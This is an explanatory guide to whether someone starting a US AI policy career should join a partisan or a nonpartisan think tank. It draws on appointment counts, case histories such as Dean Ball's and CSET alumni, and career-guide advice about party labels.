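# Partisan or nonpartisan think tank: choosing a base for a career in US AI policy

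## How think tanks differ and how political appointments are filled

Think tanks research public policy in order to influence it. Washington has more than a hundred, and people who want to work on US AI policy often start at one. Newcomers to the field will find two kinds. Aligned think tanks, which most people call partisan, include the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress (CAP). Their staff, positions and contacts belong mainly to one party's side. Nonpartisan think tanks, such as RAND, the Brookings Institution and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), work with officials of both parties and do not start from one side's programme.

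Junior staff at partisan and nonpartisan think tanks can do much the same work, such as research for a senior fellow, event planning and a good deal of drafting, but their next jobs may differ. Every president fills about 4,000 federal posts with people chosen to carry out the administration's agenda, and a newcomer may hope to reach one of them faster through an aligned think tank. Career guides raise the worry that the newcomer will still be associated with that party after the other side wins. Judging either claim requires knowing how think tanks work and which government jobs are political.

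### Types of think tank

Scholars usually sort American think tanks by how they fund research and choose its topics. A "university without students", such as Brookings, the classic case, lets its scholars set their own agendas and raises money from foundations, companies and sometimes governments. A contract researcher answers specific questions for paying clients, often government agencies. *Think tank research*, a profile by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses RAND as its example. An advocacy tank, such as Heritage or CAP, starts with an agenda and produces research to promote it. CSET is harder to classify. It is part of a university, but its leadership sets a common agenda and approves research proposals, so its analysts have less freedom than the setting suggests.

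Heritage's founding shows the difference in method. The political scientist E.J. Fagan recounted it in an interview with Grossmann (2024), *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), then the leading conservative think tank, published a study against federal subsidies for supersonic passenger jets about a week after Congress voted on them. Two congressional aides, Paul Weyrich and Ed Feulner, asked AEI's president why he had not released it sooner. He answered that he wasn't trying to influence the vote. Weyrich and Feulner did want to influence votes, and in 1973 they helped found Heritage, which times its research to Congress's calendar and then lobbies on it. When Democrats set up CAP in 2003, its founders informally asked Heritage's managers how to organise it.

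However, a think tank's method does not determine its party alignment. The Federation of American Scientists does advocacy without aligning with either party, while AEI still runs much like a university and works mostly with Republicans.

### What "nonpartisan" means on a website

Think tanks of this kind are mostly charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts. In return, under the rule in the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, the charity may not take part, even indirectly, in a campaign for or against any candidate. Because the rule concerns candidates, not ideology, a charity can call itself nonpartisan however conservative or progressive its views are.

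The Center for American Progress calls itself "independent, nonpartisan" in the first sentence of its *About Us* page and writes "As progressives, we believe" in the next paragraph. The America First Policy Institute also calls itself a "non-partisan research institute" in *Our Mission*. Two of its founders, Linda McMahon and Brooke Rollins, became Secretary of Education and Secretary of Agriculture in Donald Trump's second administration (Ballotpedia, *America First Policy Institute*). The Heritage Foundation (2017) was more open about its politics and said its mission was to "formulate and promote conservative public policies".

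How much a think tank may lobby depends on its tax status, as Chung (2024) explains for the Congressional Research Service in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. A 501(c)(3) charity may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its work. A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation may lobby without limit, and may also campaign as long as campaigning is not its main activity. Some aligned think tanks therefore keep a 501(c)(4) sister organisation. Heritage has Heritage Action and CAP has the CAP Action Fund. In 2012, they were the only think tanks with both an advocacy arm and registered lobbyists, according to Roll Call's *Think Tanks or Partisan Advocates?*. CAP staff have often worked for both CAP and its Action Fund at once. An applicant should ask which organisation would be the employer, since one that can campaign is probably a stronger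 sign of party allegiance on a CV.

According to Chung, contacting the executive branch about whom to appoint does not count as lobbying, but pressing the Senate to confirm a nominee appears to. A charity can therefore send a president's staff as many names as it likes without using up its lobbying allowance.

### Four tests of alignment

Since the label is so little help, it is better to look at people and money. Fagan (2020), in *Information Wars*, his doctoral dissertation, counts a think tank as party-aligned if it employs past or future appointees of one party, works mainly with that party, covers a broad range of its priorities and draws on the same network of donors. With one addition from Fagan's later analysis, an applicant can turn this into four questions:

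- Who funds it? Charities must report large donors to the tax authorities, but the names generally stay private, so the answer depends on what the think tank chooses to publish.
- Where did its alumni serve? Staff biographies usually show this, and it is the easiest test to run.
- Whose officials attend? Event pages help, as do lists of congressional witnesses.
- Do the conclusions come before the research? One check is to compare its estimates for several bills with those of the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's neutral scorekeeper.

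AEI is hard to classify because the evidence conflicts. Its money comes largely from the business wing of the Republican Party, and it was the fourth most common previous employer in a count of first Trump administration appointees that Fagan used, well ahead of Brookings. Yet its scholars choose their own topics, and Fagan found its estimates mixed in quality, with one on a climate bill only a little to the right of the neutral figures. For someone considering political appointments, the alumni record probably matters more than the research, because the people hiring will see the employer's name before they read any paper.

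The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), which works on budgets and social programmes, is hard to classify for a different reason. A former Carter administration official founded it, its staff move to and from Democratic offices, and its donors overlap with CAP's. But it has sent fewer people into senior posts, and it cultivates a reputation for unbiased analysis closer to that of Brookings. Fagan calls it a "less clear case". He still counts it as aligned with the Democrats, even though he told Grossmann that its numbers never differed from those of neutral experts in the cases he examined, while CAP's and Heritage's almost always did. 80,000 Hours similarly describes AEI, CBPP and CAP as having a "strong guiding ideology" and treats Brookings and RAND as more neutral.

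In many large think tanks, each programme has its own funders and culture, so an applicant should ask these questions about the AI programme as well as the institute.

### Why American parties rely on outside think tanks

Fagan argues more broadly that aligned think tanks do work that party organisations do in most other democracies. Parties everywhere need people to draft policies and defend them in public, and somewhere to keep their experts while out of office. Germany's Christian Democrats have the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which raised €177 million in 2017, €172 million of it from the federal government. American parties have no such body. Heritage, AEI, CAP and CBPP fill the gap, but they are funded by a fairly small number of rich and ideological donors and the parties do not control them. These think tanks can therefore pull a party away from the centre while advising it.

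Health reform is an example of how closely a think tank can advise the White House. In early 2010 the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat, and with it the votes to pass a revised bill in the normal way. Fagan told Grossmann that CBPP analysts wrote a memo with a thirteen-step route through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, and gave it to the Obama White House, which used it.

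The evidence for this advisory role seems strong, since it rests on who wrote, testified and took jobs. Fagan's claim that these think tanks drove polarisation is harder to establish. Their appearances before Congress track polarisation so closely that a naive reading would make them its only cause, which he says is "obviously not true". In *White Paper Trail*, a Washington Free Beacon review of Fagan's book *The Thinkers*, former White House aide Tevi Troy objects that the universities Fagan treats as neutral had become hostile to conservatives, and that many scholars at the new conservative think tanks had fled them. If Troy is right, some Republican officials will doubt any think tank's claim to be nonpartisan.

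Fagan also found that the four think tanks gave little attention to science and technology, one of the less polarised policy areas. His data mostly predate Congress's interest in AI, so this may have changed. It is still worth counting how many people an aligned think tank has working on AI.

### Political appointments and the civil service

The federal government has about two million employees. Nearly all are civil servants, who are hired by agencies on merit and stay when a new president takes office. Political appointees normally leave with the administration that chose them. *Ready to Serve*, a guide for would-be appointees from the Center for Presidential Transition, describes four kinds of political appointee.

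| Kind of appointment | Approximate number | Typical posts | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed post | 1,200 | Agency heads and their deputies, general counsels, most ambassadors | $180,000–246,400 |
| Presidential appointment without a Senate vote | 450 | Senior White House aides; part-time seats on boards | $147,649–221,900 (many part-time seats unpaid) |
| Non-career Senior Executive Service | 750 | Managers just below the top appointees | $147,649–221,900 |
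| Schedule C | 1,550 | Policy advisers, confidential assistants, schedulers | $29,299–191,900 |

Schedule C is the lowest tier and the realistic one for someone early in their career. Candidates send a CV to the transition team or to the White House's Presidential Personnel Office, which makes the selection with varying input from the agencies. Interviews follow, then a background investigation and a financial review. A CV alone rarely gets far. *U.S. Executive branch appointments*, a guide from the Trump–Biden transition, reports that 253,000 people submitted one within days of the 2008 election, and it advises getting to know people on the campaign or already in government. Its author, a career civil servant, stayed anonymous on advice that anything a candidate publishes can come up in vetting, which is a drawback for think tank researchers, whose job is to publish.

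The balance between political and career posts has shifted sharply toward political ones. *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, a report from the Partnership for Public Service, lists 1,835 Schedule C appointees at the end of January 2026, more than at any time in the previous 40 years, and 770 political members of the Senior Executive Service. During the first year of Trump's second term, the number of career senior executives fell by nearly 30%, from 8,127 to 5,837. The administration has also created Schedule G, a new class of political appointment with no legal cap, and Schedule Policy/Career, which the Partnership expects to strip job protections from tens of thousands of civil servants. The totals above don't include positions in either of these new schedules.

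The Partnership wants these trends reversed, but its counts come from the government's personnel office. Newcomers can apply for more junior political jobs than before, though for now one party fills all of them. The civil service, the usual alternative for people who don't want a party label, has become a less secure place to work until the next administration.

### Where AI policy is made

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* identifies the executive offices with the most influence over AI. Political appointees lead nearly all of them, and the civil servants under them do much of the work.

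| Office | Role in AI policy | Political jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (White House) | Coordinates agencies and sets priorities | Director (Senate-confirmed) and senior advisers |
| National Security Council (White House) | Handles AI as a security question | National security adviser and senior directors, with no Senate vote; agencies lend many of the other staff |
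| Office of Management and Budget (White House) | Prepares the president's budget request | Director and deputies (Senate-confirmed), plus a thin layer below |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Controls exports of advanced chips | Under secretary and assistant secretaries (Senate-confirmed), with some aides |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Commerce) | Tests the capabilities and risks of advanced models | Few; the work is largely technical |
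| Department of Defense | Buys, tests and deploys military AI | Secretary, under secretaries and their aides |
| Federal Trade Commission | Acts against deceptive claims about AI products | Commissioners (Senate-confirmed) and some advisers |

80,000 Hours estimates that about a tenth of the roughly 2,000 people in the Executive Office of the President are political appointees. The share is far smaller in the departments. Someone who wants to evaluate models or write chip rules may never need a political appointment, so contacts from a politically aligned think tank would help them less. However, some analysts think recent Trump policies have brought political vetting into hiring for career positions too.

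Appointments are also seldom a first job. 80,000 Hours says they are not typical for beginners without unusual connections. The main exception is the junior researcher whose boss receives a post and brings the researcher along. Few juniors can wait at a think tank for that to happen, because think tanks depend on project grants and have few posts between assistant and senior fellow. Junior staff usually leave after two or three years for government, graduate school or another policy job. A person who starts early in 2027 will probably be looking for another job around January 2029, when a new president begins filling those 4,000 posts. That person has to choose an employer now without knowing the new president's party.

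## The case for joining an aligned think tank

People who recommend an aligned think tank accept the risk that the other party will win the next presidential election. They think administrations hire people they already trust, and that a newcomer earns that trust by working for one side's think tank. Ed Feulner, Heritage's co-founder, liked to say "People are policy", according to the Heritage Foundation's *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

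In the 1970s, Heritage's founders thought Republican leaders were consulting the same experts as Democrats, reaching similar conclusions and so betraying conservatives, as Fagan explained in an interview on GBH, a Boston public broadcaster. A president who hires from a friendly think tank runs less risk of this, because the think tank has already done some of the screening. 80,000 Hours also notes that new administrations often fill political posts from ideologically aligned think tanks, especially during the transition between election and inauguration.

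### From think tank to appointment

Ed Corrigan, then a Heritage employee, handled appointments to about ten domestic departments during Trump's 2016 transition. He later described the work in a training video, and The Stennett Report published a transcript. Nonprofit staff can work on a transition without leaving their jobs, so he could stay at Heritage. Other Heritage employees acted as a "shadow transition team" that vetted possible staff, according to a Politico report cited in The New Republic's *The D.C. Think Tank Behind Donald Trump*.

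Corrigan's small team filtered names that came mostly from members of Congress, senior campaign staff and allies of the president-elect. Each candidate got a few lines on a sheet, always including who recommended them. Corrigan advised viewers to run each application as a "little mini campaign", with as many backers as they could find. A think tank can supply some of those backers, because its senior fellows may have served in the last administration and may know the people drawing up the lists. Corrigan also added people he happened to know from nonprofits, even when nobody had recommended them. A Heritage colleague could probably benefit from that more easily than a RAND analyst with better publications.

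Publications still help, because they show what a candidate would do in office. Lindsey Burke ran Heritage's education centre and wrote its 2019 blueprint for closing the Department of Education. In 2025 the administration appointed her the department's deputy chief of staff for policy and programmes.

Vetting is hurried. Rick Dearborn, who directed the 2016 transition, recalled in the same video that very few people were doing it. They read candidates' social media, and an attack on the eventual winner during the primaries could rule out an otherwise good candidate. Hurried vetters look for quick signals of loyalty, and 80,000 Hours lists several, from interning in a congressional office to donating to a campaign or joining a partisan student group. An aligned employer is another, and a strong one if its staff all take the same public line. *What the Crackup of the Heritage Foundation Says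 About the Post-Trump Right* (Zerofsky, 2026) describes such a "one-voice policy" at Heritage. According to Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026), Trump's team valued loyalty above everything else in choosing staff in 2025, so these signals probably counted for even more then.

Timing also matters. Corrigan urged candidates to join a "beachhead team", one of the groups that enter the departments at the inauguration, often without a fixed post. Competition gets harder once cabinet secretaries arrive with their own favourites. He placed some people who wanted the Justice Department in Agriculture, which had more political positions to fill, on the understanding that they could move later. Someone already working in Washington can join a beachhead team at short notice.

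A 25-year-old research assistant will not have many backers, but one boss who gets a government post may be enough to bring them in. An applicant should therefore find out whether the senior fellow they would work for is likely to go into government, and whether that person took anyone along last time.

Before the 2024 election, Heritage tried to turn all this into an organised programme. Project 2025, which it ran with more than 50 other conservative groups, is best known for its policy manual, but it also recruited and trained future appointees. Reason reported that Heritage called its personnel database a "conservative LinkedIn". A Presidential Administration Academy taught applicants how government works, and Corrigan's video was part of the course. ProPublica obtained 23 of the videos, totalling more than 14 hours. Some gave routine advice, while others covered how to outwit bureaucrats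 and avoid embarrassing disclosures under freedom of information law. Conservatives anywhere in the country could join the database, so in principle it made a job at Heritage less necessary. But applicants still needed someone to vouch for them, and Heritage's own staff had an advantage in finding someone.

### How many alumni got posts

Administrations of both parties have hired from aligned think tanks, but most of the counts come from groups with an interest in the result. Common Dreams (2018), a progressive news site, published its figure in an attack on Heritage's influence. The Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, took the Center for American Progress (CAP) figure in its *Nonprofits in the Biden Administration* (2021) from Business Insider. Heritage and the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) publish their own totals. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE),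 which monitors the far right, counts only what it calls "principals" in *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement*.

| Administration | Think tank | Count | Who is included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump | Heritage | 70 | Former employees, March 2018 | Common Dreams |
| Biden | CAP | At least 60 | People with ties to CAP, June 2021 | Capital Research Center |
| Second Trump | Heritage | Nearly 200 | Staff and training alumni, 2025 | Heritage Foundation |
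| Second Trump | Heritage | 290 | Alumni, July 2026 | Heritage, quoted by Zerofsky |
| Second Trump | Heritage | 8 | Principals | GPAHE |
| Second Trump | AFPI | 73 | Alumni, May 2025 | AFPI |
| Second Trump | AFPI | 27 | Principals | GPAHE |

Definitions probably explain most of the gap between 8 and 290. Heritage's 2025 total includes people whose only tie to it was one of its training programmes. The CAP figure also mixes recent and older ties. Kelly Magsamen went straight from a CAP vice presidency to chief of staff to the Secretary of Defense, whereas Carmel Martin left CAP in 2017, years before she joined Biden's Domestic Policy Council.

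Most political appointees must have come by routes other than these think tanks. Heritage's 290 alumni, the largest group, would fill about 7% of the roughly 4,000 political posts if they all held one. CAP's 60 would fill 1.5%.

### Dean Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation

Dean Ball is a well-documented example from AI policy. He spent about ten years in policy think tanks, including the conservative Manhattan Institute and Hoover Institution, before he turned to AI. In January 2024 he started a newsletter about it, and he became known for criticising SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for large AI models. FedScoop reported that he came to the White House after a year at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He described his appointment in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's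 AI Action Plan*. By then he had also been a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank.

A week or two after the 2024 election, Ball published an essay on what the new administration should do about AI. People he knew who were joining the administration got in touch, and he ended up talking to Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios asked whether he wanted to join the government. Ball says he never sought a job there. The office has a small, fairly fixed budget, so many of its staff formally belong to other agencies, nonprofits or universities. It took several months to find a way to bring him in.

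Ball also had to satisfy the president's personnel office. He said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that every administration asks about loyalty, but his interviewers also wanted to know whether he could work out where Trump would stand on a question the two had never discussed, such as common-law liability for AI, and argue for that position convincingly. Years in conservative policy circles would be good preparation for that.

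Ball started in April 2025 and wrote most of the AI Action Plan, a strategy with more than 90 recommendations that the White House released in July. He had done most of the research before he arrived, and he advises others to bring finished ideas because White House staff have almost no time to develop new ones. People could do the same preparation at a nonpartisan think tank. Ball returned to FAI in August, according to MeriTalk, and left the following summer to lead a policy team at OpenAI (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

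Ball's story fits the route Corrigan described, with a sponsor, a published programme and a loyalty test. It is weaker evidence that a beginner should copy him, because he had a decade of experience and his newsletter seems to have helped him at least as much as any employer did.

FAI has placed other people too. Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a critical profile by a watchdog group, reports that Kratsios is a former FAI board member. It also lists these alumni in the second Trump administration:

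- Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, who directed FAI's AI policy team, advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- Alexei Bulazel runs cyber policy at the National Security Council.
- Jon Askonas works on the State Department's policy planning staff.
- Seth Newkirk worked in the White House personnel office and then moved to the State Department.

For someone who wants an AI job, these few names are probably more relevant than Heritage's 290, because they show a small technology think tank sending people to the offices that handle AI and related questions. A similar example on the left is harder to find. None of the CAP alumni named by Capital Research Center took a post centred on AI.

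### Would they have got the jobs anyway?

Newcomers can't work out their odds from this evidence. Heritage publishes the number of alumni in government, but newcomers would need to know what share of those who wanted a post got one. In 2025 Heritage took 168 college interns, trained more than 470 people through its online academy and taught nearly 300 local students and congressional interns, which adds up to more than 900 people, excluding staff. With a pool that size, 290 appointments could still mean a small chance for each person.

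It is also hard to tell how many of these people needed the think tank to join the administration. Trump's team would have known many of AFPI's 27 principals without it. Veterans of the first Trump administration launched AFPI after he lost the 2020 election, according to Bravender's *Trump-aligned think tank announces new roster for 2nd term* (2025), and it was known in Washington as his "cabinet in waiting" (ABC News, 2025). When the new administration took many of AFPI's leaders, AFPI gave bigger roles to other first-term officials, including a former interior secretary and a former acting homeland security secretary, according to Axios' *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* (2025). GPAHE found that at least 27 current or former AFPI people had served in the first term, though they may not be the same 27 who joined the second.

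Democrats do the same. Capital Research Center notes that Obama officials commonly joined think tanks during Trump's first term, and that many of them returned to government under Biden. A think tank can keep former officials employed and visible while their party is out of power. These examples don't show that working at one can get someone with no government experience appointed.

Supporters can reply that aligned think tanks are a good place for a newcomer to find a sponsor because they employ many former and future officials. This seems right, but none of the counts separates juniors who followed a boss into office from everyone else. A fair test would compare how many similar junior researchers at aligned and nonpartisan think tanks later became appointees. Without such a test, the case for aligned think tanks rests on a plausible mechanism and some individual careers.

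### When a think tank falls out of favour

An aligned think tank's access also depends on which faction controls the party. Many Heritage staff told Zerofsky that they had prepared Project 2025 with Florida governor Ron DeSantis in mind. Then DeSantis dropped out and Trump won the nomination. When the press began to attack the project's plans, Trump denied knowing anything about the project. Former staff say his campaign managers phoned Heritage to demand that it stop linking the project to the next Republican administration. After the election, Heritage's leaders scrambled to find places for their people, while leaders of AFPI, which had published a similar but less conspicuous manual, became cabinet secretaries.

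Russell Vought's case shows how much association with Project 2025 could hurt. Vought had run the Office of Management and Budget in Trump's first term, and he wrote a chapter of the Project 2025 manual. According to a book by two New York Times reporters that Zerofsky cites, that link ruled him out for his old job at first, and he got it only because JD Vance and the Trump adviser Stephen Miller intervened, which is help a junior analyst would be unlikely to get.

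Yet the campaign's anger did not keep contributors out of the administration for long. GPAHE counted 17 people who had worked directly on the project's policy plan among the administration's principals, and by October 2025 Trump was writing cheerfully about a meeting with "Russ Vought, he of Project 2025 fame". Brookings goes further than GPAHE and names Heritage, through Project 2025, as one of three outside groups to which Trump gave key planning roles. This seems to conflict with Zerofsky's account of Heritage on the sidelines, although her sources include former staff with grievances. Perhaps the planning was useful even though Heritage lost its say over who got the jobs.

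That same month Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, defended the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who had interviewed the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. McCammon (2025) reported in *A rift in MAGA has top Heritage Foundation officials leaving to join* that by December more than a dozen staff were leaving for a group founded by former vice president Mike Pence. Zerofsky later reported that 18 had gone to Pence's group and that 293 people had left Heritage since 2021. Longtime employees told her that contacts in congressional offices and embassies no longer wanted to be seen with Heritage. Some of those who left had not changed their views. Andrew Hale, a trade analyst, said he had been the last person at Heritage promoting free trade.

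Republicans are divided on AI policy. In 2025 the Heritage Foundation's technology centre helped defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order meant to weaken those laws. An AI researcher at a conservative think tank could therefore have spent the year supporting its position and ended up at odds with a Republican White House. Before accepting a job, an applicant should check where the think tank stands on the AI questions that divide its party.

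### The argument from conviction

Committed conservatives and progressives can reply that they give up very little by joining an aligned think tank. A Democratic personnel office is unlikely to appoint someone who has argued for years that the Department of Education should close, wherever that person works, because vetters can see their publications and social media. Joining an aligned think tank also gives committed conservatives and progressives colleagues who share their aims and may one day be able to hire them.

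This argument is strong for someone seeking a political appointment, but much weaker for someone whose firm views are mostly about AI and who could work for either party. That person could lose the option of working for the other party, and may gain access that lasts only one presidential term. Pretending to be a partisan would not solve the problem. Personnel officers may ask a candidate to predict the president's view and argue for it, and a think tank like Heritage expects its staff to publicly support its positions for as long as they work there.

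## The case for joining a nonpartisan think tank

Many people who want to work on AI policy have firm views about AI but little loyalty to either party. A nonpartisan think tank appeals to them mainly because their careers there depend less on who wins elections. The presidency has switched parties at each of the last three elections, so someone who can serve only one party may spend half their career with that party out of the White House.

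They also think AI policy needs both parties. Lasting rules on AI will probably take an act of Congress, and big bills seldom pass with only one party's votes. An analyst who thinks only about their own career would overlook the risk of politicising AI safety. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI policy in the US government* lists this among the ways a newcomer could do harm, since opponents can more easily dismiss an idea associated with one party.

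Finally, they believe a party label is hard to remove. This belief matters most when choosing a first job, and it rests mainly on advice in career guides.

### Advice on party labels

80,000 Hours counts flexibility as career capital and warns that people can lose it by accident if they become too closely associated with one party or set of issues, though it adds that this "can often be worth it". It says a think tank affiliation can "constrain or boost" a career, depending on who is in power. Its career review says more bluntly that anyone with past ties to one party, even donations, is "effectively locked into that party for many roles".

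A 2021 guide to Washington think tanks makes the milder claim that working for a partisan employer may make certain later jobs harder to get, especially while the other party controls the White House or Congress.

*Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* has the fullest list of things that can mark someone as partisan, including jobs and internships at partisan think tanks and even donations of a few dollars. It warns that someone tied to one party may find it hard to ever take up opportunities with the other. But it also tells students not to be alarmed, because these signals fade and many policy employers hardly care about them. The warning and the reassurance are consistent if the lasting damage is confined to openly political jobs, such as appointments and posts with members of Congress, which is probably the intended meaning.

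All of this is practitioners' judgement. The undergraduate guide draws on its authors' years in Washington and anonymous advice from about 20 policy professionals, and the think tank guide draws on conversations with dozens of people. Nobody counted how many applicants with a party label were turned away, or compared them with similar applicants who had none. The guides' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they recommend one another and come from a small community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

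### Jobs that depend less on who wins

The civil service is the largest employer that stays open to a nonpartisan analyst. It also hires people with party ties, but an analyst without a partisan label has less to explain. Some agencies do have political reputations. According to 80,000 Hours, people often see the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency as left-leaning, and the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security as more conservative.

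80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior one takes a long time. It is more positive about people who arrive with experience from elsewhere, such as a think tank. RAND has a particular advantage because it is a government research contractor, and people commonly move between these contractors and the government. National security jobs at contractors can also come with a security clearance, which makes an applicant easier to hire because the background check can take more than a year.

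Nearly all staff jobs in Congress are partisan, on committees as well as in members' offices, and people who pick a party rarely switch. Working at a nonpartisan think tank lets an analyst put off choosing a party. In the meantime, they can brief both sides of a committee, testify for whichever side invites them, and find out which offices they would like to work for. Congress also employs nonpartisan researchers at the Congressional Research Service, the Congressional Budget Office and the Government Accountability Office.

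### Appointees from nonpartisan think tanks

Nonpartisan think tanks also send people into political posts. The day after Joe Biden's inauguration, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which works on defence and foreign policy, congratulated nine experts and alumni and two board members on joining his administration (CNAS, 2021). Capital Research Center counted more than a dozen people who joined from the foreign policy programme at Brookings, and Brookings published its own list. Kathleen Hicks left the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another security think tank, to become deputy secretary of defense.

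CSET is the best example for AI. Jason Matheny, its founding director, took a senior technology job in the Biden White House, and Ben Buchanan, who had led its work on AI and cybersecurity, became a White House adviser on AI. Saif Khan, a CSET researcher on semiconductors, went to the National Security Council and later to the Commerce Department. CSET's record on AI in that administration is stronger than CAP's.

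However, these counts exaggerate the think tanks' role. Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, and Victoria Nuland are each counted for both CNAS and Brookings, and Haines also had ties to the Carnegie Endowment. At Brookings, both women were nonresident fellows, positions that are usually unpaid and often involve little contact with the think tank's daily work. Think tanks give most of these titles to people who are already well established.

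People sometimes cite the more striking figure that over 60% of assistant secretaries of state early in the Obama administration came from think tanks. The 2021 think tank guide repeats it without naming the think tanks. The figure would support joining a nonpartisan think tank if most of them came from Brookings, but the opposite choice if most came from CAP. It also covers only one rank in one department, and "came from" could include nonresident fellows.

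Christine Wormuth's career shows more clearly how a nonpartisan think tank can fit into a political career. The White House's *President Biden Announces His Intent to Nominate 11 Key Administration Leaders* (2021) gives her history. She spent almost seven years as a Pentagon civil servant, later became a senior fellow at CSIS, and joined the Obama administration as an appointee in 2009. She was running a centre at RAND when Biden's transition team chose her to lead its review of the Defense Department. Biden then nominated her as secretary of the army. RAND gave her somewhere to work while her party was out of power, much as CAP did for others.

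But Wormuth, like everyone else on these lists, served Democrats. Fewer people seem to have gone from nonpartisan think tanks into Republican administrations. Elbridge Colby went from CNAS to the Pentagon in Trump's first term, returned to CNAS, and became under secretary of defense for policy in 2025. Some Brookings alumni also served in Trump's first term.

A nonpartisan think tank may employ both Democrats and Republicans, who go into government when their own party wins. 80,000 Hours says political appointees almost always need an affiliation with the party in the White House. An analyst who wants an appointment will have to show one eventually, but at a nonpartisan think tank they can wait until they know more about both parties and their own views.

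### When Republicans reject the label

The main objection is that "nonpartisan" may mean little to the people doing the hiring. RAND, for example, has worked for administrations of both parties since the 1940s, but in December 2023 Politico reported that its staff had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, which made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism and a leading funder of work on AI risk. Critics saw this as a wealthy movement using a neutral institution to write federal policy.

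Helping an administration with a technical order is ordinary work for RAND, and it would presumably do the same for Republicans. But Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, and a Republican vetter who sees work on it in an analyst's CV may pay more attention to the connection to Biden than to the technical skill.

In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, accusing the organisers of globalism and hatred of the president, and then suspended participation in think tank events generally. Defence analysts lost one of their usual ways to meet officials. The suspension formally applied to think tanks aligned with the administration too, but their staff were more likely to have friends at the Pentagon.

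Prestige may also count for less with some administrations. Under Biden, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in Trump's first term, according to 80,000 Hours. If a degree from a famous university can lose value this way, a job at a famous research institute might too.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. He was removed after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes this to his ties to Anthropic, the AI company best known for warning about the technology's dangers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised he had worked there. Mitchell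 (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes a vaguer explanation from a Commerce official, who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had a more familiar background for a Republican appointee, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months (The Daily Signal, *SCOOP*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head, and it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By then, its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office and it had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. Some critics feared political interference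 in its findings, while others thought a closer link to the president might bring it more money and attention.

Burns came from Anthropic, not a think tank, and Anthropic was an unusually sensitive former employer. By July the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on its new models. His removal is therefore weak evidence of how the administration would treat an analyst from CSET, but it does show that people can get a political label from working for an employer with no party affiliation.

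That label may spread to think tanks. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) told readers of the conservative Washington Examiner that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. A Republican official who has read several stories like this may distrust anyone who works on AI risk, including staff at a think tank that has never taken a side in an election. Before accepting a job, an applicant should find out who funds the think tank's AI programme, because some donors support such programmes at many think tanks.

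An analyst with technical knowledge and no party affiliation may find a Republican senator's office easier to work with than a Republican White House. In June 2026, for example, Republican senator Ted Budd praised the centre's "informed experts" and asked for more of their research (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). He sent copies of the letter to the commerce secretary and the White House chief of staff.

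### Putting numbers on a political record

In October 2025, a guide to how political donations can hurt a career tried to turn such signals into a score. It is for technical people who care about AI safety, might one day work in government and don't have strong party views. Readers add up points to see whether they are an exceptionally good fit for a Republican administration. The guide advises anyone who scores at least 11 to give nothing to Democrats and to consider applying straight away. The table shows some of the items.

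| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Has a security clearance | +4 |
| Is willing to work in the Trump administration, despite lower pay and less stability | +3 |
| Can get excited about Trump's agenda | +2 |
| Understands and respects Republican culture | +2 |
| Has connections in Republican circles, or is building them | +1 |
| Has ever given to Democrats, or to a prominent anti-Trump Republican | −1 |
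| Has given to Hillary Clinton, Joe Biden or Kamala Harris | −2 |
| Has given Democrats at least $1,000 | −1 |
| Has given to Democrats in the last four years | −1 |
| Has an obvious public link to effective altruism or AI safety | −1 |
| Has worked at an institution with strong links to either | −1 |
| That institution has a "doomer" image or little technical standing | −1 |

The deductions add up. Someone who gave Harris $1,000 in 2024 loses five points. A researcher from an AI safety organisation can lose three without ever donating to a politician, the same deduction as for a small donation to Hillary Clinton in 2016. In effect, the author treats a background in AI safety as a mild sign of being a Democrat.

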